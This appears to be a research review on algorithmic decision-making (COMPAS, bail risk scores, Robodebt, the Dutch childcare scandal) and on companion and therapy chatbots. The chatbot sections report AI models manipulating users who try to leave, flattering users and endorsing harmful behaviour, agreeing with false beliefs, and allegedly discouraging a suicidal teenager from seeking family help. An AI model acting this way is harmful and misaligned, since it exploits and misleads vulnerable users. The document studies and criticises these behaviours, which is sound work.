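Most of these tools are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in their research review *Man and Machine*, concluded that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods. They could find only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a more typical tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing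 court, along with a yes-or-no warning about violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a bail recommendation.

The predictions are better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. Suppose we pick one person who was rearrested and one who wasn't, and check whether the tool gave the first person the higher score. A coin toss would rank them correctly half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that did so between 64% and 73% of the time.

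Rearrest is also only a proxy for crime, as the two defendants from differently policed neighbourhoods showed. Missed court dates are a cleaner measure, because the court itself records them. But a judge mainly worries about people who flee, and the records also count people who mixed up the date or couldn't get a lift.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by a company then called Northpointe. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more as "higher risk". The table shows the results for the county's Black and white defendants.

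| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The second row gives the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. The third row gives the false negative rates, which show that COMPAS gave lower-risk scores to people who did reoffend much more often when they were white. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

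Northpointe based its defence on the last row. About 60% of defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again, whatever their race, so a judge could read the score the same way for everyone. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of racial bias and accused the reporters of faulty statistics. ProPublica replied that it accepted the 60% figure but objected to who was harmed by the other 40% of predictions.

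Northpointe and ProPublica had each correctly answered a different question. Northpointe asked how many of the people COMPAS flagged were rearrested, while ProPublica asked how many of the people who weren't rearrested had been flagged. A judge looking at a score needs Northpointe's answer, because nobody yet knows what the defendant will do. A defendant who would not be rearrested has more reason to care about ProPublica's answer.

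ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it doesn't settle the dispute in either side's favor. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had failed to apply its two-year cut-off properly to people who reoffended, which raised the apparent rearrest rate across the sample from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the figures Northpointe relied on, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

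### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were mathematically linked. The proof needs four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who are rearrested.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged.
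- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool had flagged.

In a group of N people, p × N are rearrested, and the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. Because a fraction PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the number of people who are not rearrested, (1 − p) × N, gives:

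FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV and TPR of 0.6.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
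| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

This would happen even if the tool had no information about race. Its makers could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 280 harmless people in the second group instead of 120. But then only 180 of the 460 flags in that group would be correct, or 39%, so the same flag would indicate a different level of risk in each group. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, but no real risk score is anywhere near that accurate.

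The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from the base rates. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 63%. If both groups had matched those figures, their different base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That 16-point difference is roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica found. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black people who were rearrested than of the white people who were.

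This doesn't clear COMPAS of racial bias, because the base rates count arrests rather than crimes. If police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% would come from policing. The PPVs could then be equal for arrest but unequal for crime, and Northpointe's test would not detect the inequality.

Even with perfect records of crime, people would have to choose which kind of equality to keep. Those who think a warning should mean the same thing for every defendant will side with Northpointe, while those who think people who would not reoffend should run the same risk of a false alarm, whatever their race, will side with ProPublica. They could accept every number in the table and still disagree, so the task is strongly value-laden. The choice of cut-off depends just as much on values. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender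 is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the threshold formula, that would put the cut-off anywhere from a 28% chance of reoffending down to about 6%, and in Broward County a 6% cut-off might have flagged nearly everybody.

### Could an algorithm beat the judges?

Judges also make false positive and false negative errors, although their error rates are rarely published. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm in 2018, using bail cases from New York City. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated the results of letting it decide whom to release.

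The judges were inconsistent about risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants at every level of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges gave a lot of weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and to be hard on low-risk defendants accused of something serious.

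In the simulation, the model could cut "crime", which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. These potential gains are large, and anyone who wants AI kept out of bail decisions has to consider the people who might stay in jail as a result. But the estimates assume that judges follow the model's recommendations.

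Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, argue that the effects of risk scores depend heavily on what judges do with them. Kentucky made the scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and the economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

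The number of people released from jail rose only slightly. According to the abstract of Stevenson's study, in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), missed court dates and pretrial crime increased, and the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention. The judges who gradually returned to their old habits may therefore have had some reason to, though it is hard to say whether they were reacting to the results or just disliked the tool.

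Virginia's experience with sentencing is similar. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. One reason is that the scores count youth against defendants, because young people reoffend more, while many judges treat youth as a reason for mercy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that if judges had strictly followed Virginia's tool, imprisonment would have fallen overall, but young people would have received relatively longer sentences and reoffending would have been slightly higher.

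But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges were also more likely to depart from the tool's advice in ways that lengthened Black defendants' sentences.

### The trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The best evidence comes from randomised trials of the PSA. Researchers randomly chose half of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019 and gave the court official in charge the PSA's scores and recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that the scores influenced decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, officials released 45% without requiring cash when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't.

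This had no measurable effect on what happened afterwards. In the group with scores, 28% of cases led to a new arrest or citation, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA wasn't very good at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently depending on the bail decision.

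Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial to examine what would have happened if officials had always followed the PSA. The decisions would probably have been worse than those officials made alone, mainly because more people who would have behaved well without cash bail would have been required to post it. This is nearly the opposite of the New York result. But neither result is much evidence about the other tool, because the New York model was a much more sophisticated predictor that researchers designed after the fact, while Dane County tested a simple tool in real use.

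A June 2026 analysis by Imai and colleagues of 9,855 cases in a sister trial in Utah found that judges were harsher than the PSA. In 53% of cases without the PSA, judges required cash from someone the tool would have recommended releasing without cash. The figure was 46% when judges could see the recommendation.

Imai and colleagues judge whether that was an improvement by sorting defendants according to what each would do under either decision. Some would be rearrested under both decisions, and some under neither. Cash bail would prevent a new arrest for some people and cause one for others, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A normal risk score can't separate these groups because it only predicts what happens if the judge releases the person without bail. Even for a man with a 60% risk, requiring bail achieves nothing if it wouldn't change what he does.

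Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the researchers estimated averages and tried many ways of weighing the harm of bail, the harm of a new crime, and regret at having been needlessly harsh. When they treated bail as a serious harm, showing judges the PSA came out better over a wider range of cases. Under other weights, the result was unclear or favoured judges who hadn't seen it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge each use by tested results, because even a large randomised trial couldn't show whether the tool helped until somebody had decided how bad it is to jail a person needlessly.

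### Loomis and the courts today

A defendant's more immediate concern is whether he can challenge the score. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, the score described groups instead of him, and it took his sex into account.

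The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers on his own questionnaire, and that the judge would have given him the same sentence without COMPAS. But it held that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for their sentence. Reports containing scores must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is a trade secret and that some studies had found it more likely to rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

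The ruling left the final decision to a person, but the warnings include no guidance for judges on how to use a score that may be biased by an unknown amount. Loomis also couldn't check how the formula weighed his answers.

Ten years later, risk scores are an ordinary part of American criminal justice, and they have changed less than either their supporters or their critics expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Unlike the experiments Johnson cites, their review found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In Virginia, the scores' influence faded over time. High-quality studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Europe's high-risk rules for AI in courts have not yet taken effect.

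### Robodebt

Welfare agencies have done far more documented harm with simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The scheme used no machine learning, and its main calculation was a division.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year. The Robodebt software divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. A woman might be out of work from July to December, correctly report no income and receive benefits, then earn A$26,000 from January to June. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 a fortnight all year and treat her six months of reports as false. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. If she couldn't,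 or never saw the letter asking her to, the government could demand the money back.

Averaging works for people with steady pay, but people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have it, so the method worked worst for the people it was used on. Previously, staff had generally checked a mismatch with the employer before raising a debt. The scheme removed most of that work, which accounted for much of the expected saving.

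The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million in compensation on top of an earlier settlement.

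The commission's account of what officials knew is at least as damning as the arithmetic. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. Tribunals later said the same when individuals challenged their debts. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept sending letters to everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

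### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare allowance as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers got no information about why an application had scored high.

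For many families, the worst harm came after the selection. The tax authority interpreted the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of their own contribution could have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. People lost their homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. The country's highest administrative court supported this interpretation until October 2019.

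*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, found that fundamental principles of the rule of law had been violated. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. By 2025, officials had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The model does not account for all 40,000 cases. Human investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies on suspicion and accused the parents who used them without checking each family. Nobody seems to have established how many families would have avoided accusation without the model.

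### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for closer review. A June 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describes how the city did nearly everything critics of such systems recommend. It used a model whose workings people could inspect, and left out nationality, sex and age. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, most of whom remained opposed, and it tested for bias before using the model on real applicants.

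In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers had left nationality out of the model's inputs, but other facts about a person can indicate it. They then changed the weights of the examples in the training data until the gap had largely closed. In 2023, the city tried the model on live applications for about three months.

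Smart Check was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the ones with real problems. The city dropped it at the end of the trial.

Supporters of testing can fairly call this a success, because the pilot stopped a bad system from spreading. But the model had passed its earlier tests, so a city that skipped the live trial would have adopted it. Amsterdam was also unusually patient, and a poorer council that had already announced the savings might have found it harder to stop.

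### Errors, values and the chance to object

These cases involve three kinds of failure, and it helps to imagine fixing one at a time.

If Robodebt had used correct fortnightly earnings, it would have been a fairly ordinary debt collection scheme. There was a right answer under the law to whether the woman in the example owed money, and hardly anyone who knew the facts would have disputed it. So one of the largest harms in this section came from a task that involved hardly any value judgment and no emotion. Value choices did make the harm worse, above all the decision to make claimants disprove debts the government hadn't proved.

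Better predictions would have helped the Dutch parents much less. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the investigations more fairly, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents who made small mistakes. That harm came mostly from a value judgement about how harshly to treat errors. People wrote the rule, applied it and upheld it in court without any help from software.

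In the COMPAS dispute, no correction to the data would tell a court which equality to keep.

Misalignment harm occurs in all three cases. If a court wants to prevent crime but uses a score built on arrests, its system has the wrong target, although nobody knows how many people this has put in jail. Robodebt also relied on a bad proxy when it used average income to estimate fortnightly income. But because officials carried on after being told that this was unlawful, the later harm looks more like deliberate misuse of a bad tool.

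An easy way to object would have limited the damage whichever kind of failure came first. Robodebt debts tended to be overturned when challenged, but few people had the payslips, money or nerve to challenge them. Human review helps only if the reviewer can see what went wrong and is free to act on it. Officials in Dane County could question a defendant's lawyer, and they were free to ignore the PSA and often did. The Dutch reviewers saw a high score with no reason for it, and a rule made it difficult for them to be lenient.

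## Companion chatbots and personal advice

Companion chatbots mostly talk to people about their feelings and their lives, unlike Robodebt, which seriously harmed people without comforting or flattering any of them. If emotional conversation with AI is harmful in itself, people who discuss their feelings with a chatbot should end up worse off than people who discuss something else with the same chatbot. Three randomised trials come close to testing this.

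### Changing the topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of conversation and a version of the chatbot. The conversations were personal (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology) or open-ended, and the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

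In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues suggested that discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended chat did, but less dependent on the chatbot. In the revised version, they report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes.

That counts somewhat against separating objective tasks from emotional ones, though the trial could easily have missed a small effect, with only about 327 people in each kind of conversation. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, far less than a devoted user of a companion app might. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether any of them would have been better off without one.

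Newspapers paid more attention to the finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, though it can't account for what happened during the month. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he may get lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and the data would then make the chatbot look responsible for loneliness the breakup caused. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* quotes Fang's own warning against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

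*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that also assigned topics, involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, ranging from cold and formal to chatty and confiding.

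The people who had emotional conversations finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (the plausible range is 0.01 to 0.11). If we picked one person at random from each group, the policy debater would have better emotional health about 52% of the time. The emotional group also came to rely on the chatbot more, by nearly 9 points on a 100-point scale.

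This experiment supports the split, but the emotional conversations may have failed to help people rather than harmed them. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only a single conversation. A month later, the people who had talked about their feelings every day were doing about as well as the single-conversation group, while the policy debaters were doing slightly better. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. It also implies that arguing about government policy with a chatbot is good for people, which I doubt anyone would have predicted.

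Making the chatbot seek a relationship had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, but it increased their attachment. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had emotional conversations instead of policy debates. The estimate rose to one extra person for every 11 when the conversations were emotional and the chatbot also sought a relationship, which is roughly what a companion app offers.

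*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the third trial, in which 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, as they might have after discussing it with a friend. Two to three weeks later there was no difference. About the same proportion of each group had a serious worsening of anxiety or depression.

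About 75% of those who discussed a problem with the chatbot later said they had followed its advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. If people follow advice that readily, its quality matters a great deal. The advice in this trial was mostly harmless. A filter removed dangerous replies, but without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one.

### Relief tonight and wellbeing next year

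Companion apps can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, including De Freitas's own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred throughout a week of daily use but didn't build up. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the relief.

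Longer trials are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection partly supports the trial's conclusion, because being able to meet is one advantage a fellow student has over a chatbot. The results of the shorter and longer trials are also compatible, since a person can feel better after every chat and still be just as lonely after two weeks.

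*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games without AI, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could only have detected fairly large effects. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but they were judging the effect themselves, and the measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

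*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that people's reactions to a chatbot researchers give them can resemble their reactions to a companion they chose. In the study, 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week, and by the third week their perceptions of it were converging on their perceptions of their own companions. This doesn't show that the two would have the same effects on their lives.

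Studies that last a year mostly follow people who have already chosen to use companions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters and invented partners, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the app more at the start tended to use it more at the end. Heavier use at the end was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing.

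Each link in that chain is fairly weak, and the combined effect is weaker still. Someone one standard deviation above average in early use would have wellbeing an estimated 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through these routes. Early use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone who moves to a city where they know nobody, for example, will see fewer people and may talk to a chatbot as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants are missing from the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

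Other observational studies have found similar results. An earlier survey of Character.AI users by some of the same Stanford researchers linked companionship with lower wellbeing, but it surveyed them only once. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months, and Zhang and colleagues list that study among those linking AI companions to loneliness and related problems. De Freitas points out that a 12-month study of this kind lacks a comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

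The short trials found little harm from companion chatbots. The long studies found some, though not much, and couldn't establish its cause. The harm may take longer than a month to appear, or unhappy people may be drawn to companions. I suspect both are partly true, but only a year-long trial that gave some people a companion and kept others from using one could settle the question.

### Chatbots that won't let people leave

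Companion apps mostly make money from engagement, so their makers have a reason to keep conversations going. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty, when users tried to say goodbye. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described the character grabbing the user's wrist.

These tactics significantly increased engagement in experiments with members of the public. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The audit found no such manipulation in a sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish. All six apps hold emotional conversations, so emotional conversation alone can't explain the manipulation.

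Time spent is a proxy for how much a user values the product, but it is misleading when someone stays despite wanting to leave. The audit recorded only the apps' replies, so it can't show whether the harm was misalignment that came from training or something the companies intended.

Users' ratings are a better proxy than time spent, but they have a similar flaw. In the UK trial, participants at first rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. A company that trains on reactions to single conversations would overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

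I think the trouble comes largely from the business model, since video apps and mobile games chase engagement too, but emotion also contributes. Guilt only works on someone who cares about the character, and De Freitas argues that a companion that acts hurt draws on people's urge to look after others, as well as their need for comfort. A spreadsheet company with the same financial incentive would be much less able to exploit those feelings.

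### Flattery and personal conflicts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being truthful or giving good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. This is close to a textbook example of harm from misalignment, since neither the company nor most users wanted the result.

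Milder flattery is common when people ask chatbots about their private lives. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on research in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng of Stanford, in which chatbots tended to side even with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour. On average, the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

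benmtappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that these experiments compare one AI with another, when the real alternative is often a friend, who may well take your side too. In one experiment, the researchers had told the comparison AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable. Few people have friends like that, or keep them. The experiments do show that a company's choice of style affects how its users behave after an argument. They don't show that users would have behaved better without AI.

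*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 US adults, who either discussed personal topics with an assigned AI every other day or, in the control group, were not assigned one. The AI had three versions, all given the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged the user.

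By the end, participants who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with others. The difference seems to have arisen because the sycophantic AI came closer to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Participants who used the neutral AI felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic AI the gap was only 0.13 points.

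Both groups talked about the same kinds of personal topics, so the topic can't explain the difference. The effect was also about three times the size of the one the UK trial found for emotional topics. The comparison is rough because the two trials measured different things, but it suggests that how a chatbot discusses someone's marriage can matter more than whether it discusses it.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This doesn't fit neatly with the *Science* results, and part of the effect in the earlier work may have come from the contrast with a critical AI.

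When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. A company that gave its customers the style they picked would give most of them the one that left people less satisfied with their friends. Sycophancy also extends beyond personal matters, as models agree with users' factual mistakes too.

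### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

I think the best evidence for separating objective tasks from emotional ones comes from research on training. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford retrained five language models to write more warmly, then tested them on factual and medical questions. The warmer models made more mistakes, by about seven percentage points on average. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models retrained to be colder didn't get worse in the same way, so retraining alone can't explain the result.

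If warmth makes a model less reliable, and least reliable with someone who is upset, that is a good reason to keep emotional support out of a product that people also consult about their medication. But this supports separating the two kinds of work more than banning one of them. The mistakes were also about facts, so a company could limit a warm chatbot to objective questions and still get the extra errors.

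The trade-off may be avoidable. When Kirk and colleagues made their model more relationship-seeking, its scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of normal across the range they used in the trial. Its sycophancy increased sharply, from 37% at the coldest setting they tested to 89% at the warmest. In current models, warmth seems hard to separate from sycophancy but may be easier to separate from weaker knowledge and reasoning. Human nurses and teachers manage to be kind without agreeing with false claims, so warmth presumably doesn't require sycophancy.

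### The lawsuits over deaths

Average results from trials are a poor guide to the worst cases, several of which have led to lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and encouraged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so the allegations never went to trial. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

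Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. They allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that he had broken its rules and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. That month, lawyers filed seven more suits against the company, four of them over suicides. The lawyers said the users had begun by asking for help with things like schoolwork, research and recipes.

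Garcia's case fits the split between objective and emotional tasks well, because romance was much of what the product offered. The Raine case fits less easily, because a rule that allowed ChatGPT for homework would have allowed the product he was using. The rule would have protected him only if the chatbot had also detected when the conversation stopped being about homework. A third of the participants in the UK trial had also used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, most of them through a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

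### What the state laws require

Three of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots illustrate the range of safeguards they require.

| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; tell users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a person |
| California | January 2026 | Publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users; disclose that the chatbot is AI if someone could reasonably be fooled; remind known minors to take breaks every three hours and keep sexually explicit material from them |
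| Washington | January 2027 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI and respond to suicidal users; for minors, prevent manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship |

California also lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages. None of the three laws bars AI from emotional conversation with adults.

The reminders probably won't do much to prevent attachment. Participants in the UK trial knew they were talking to AI, and many still became attached. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Reminders might do more for someone who has lost track of what they are talking to, but the trial didn't test that.

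Washington's approach fits the evidence on manipulation and flattery more closely. It bans techniques such as acting lonely or hurt when a user tries to leave and praising users excessively to build attachment. But the bans protect only minors, and the people who preferred the sycophantic AI were adults.

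## Therapy chatbots and crisis lines

US states have tried to keep AI out of therapy more often than out of any other emotional task. Therapy is also easier to test than companionship because people broadly agree on its purpose. A treatment for depression, for example, should make people less depressed, which researchers can measure with standard questionnaires.

### Do therapy chatbots work?

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) is the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, some received a chatbot called Therabot, with daily reminders to use it for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. In all three groups of patients, symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting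 list, and the difference persisted four weeks after the reminders stopped. Users sent Therabot 260 messages on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

Comparing users with people on a waiting list shows roughly what would have happened without the chatbot, which is the right comparison for someone who has no other help. But it can't separate the effect of Therabot's replies from the effects of daily reminders or of expecting to get better. People on a waiting list may also put off helping themselves because they think treatment is coming, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Heinz and colleagues call for trials that give the comparison group something to do.

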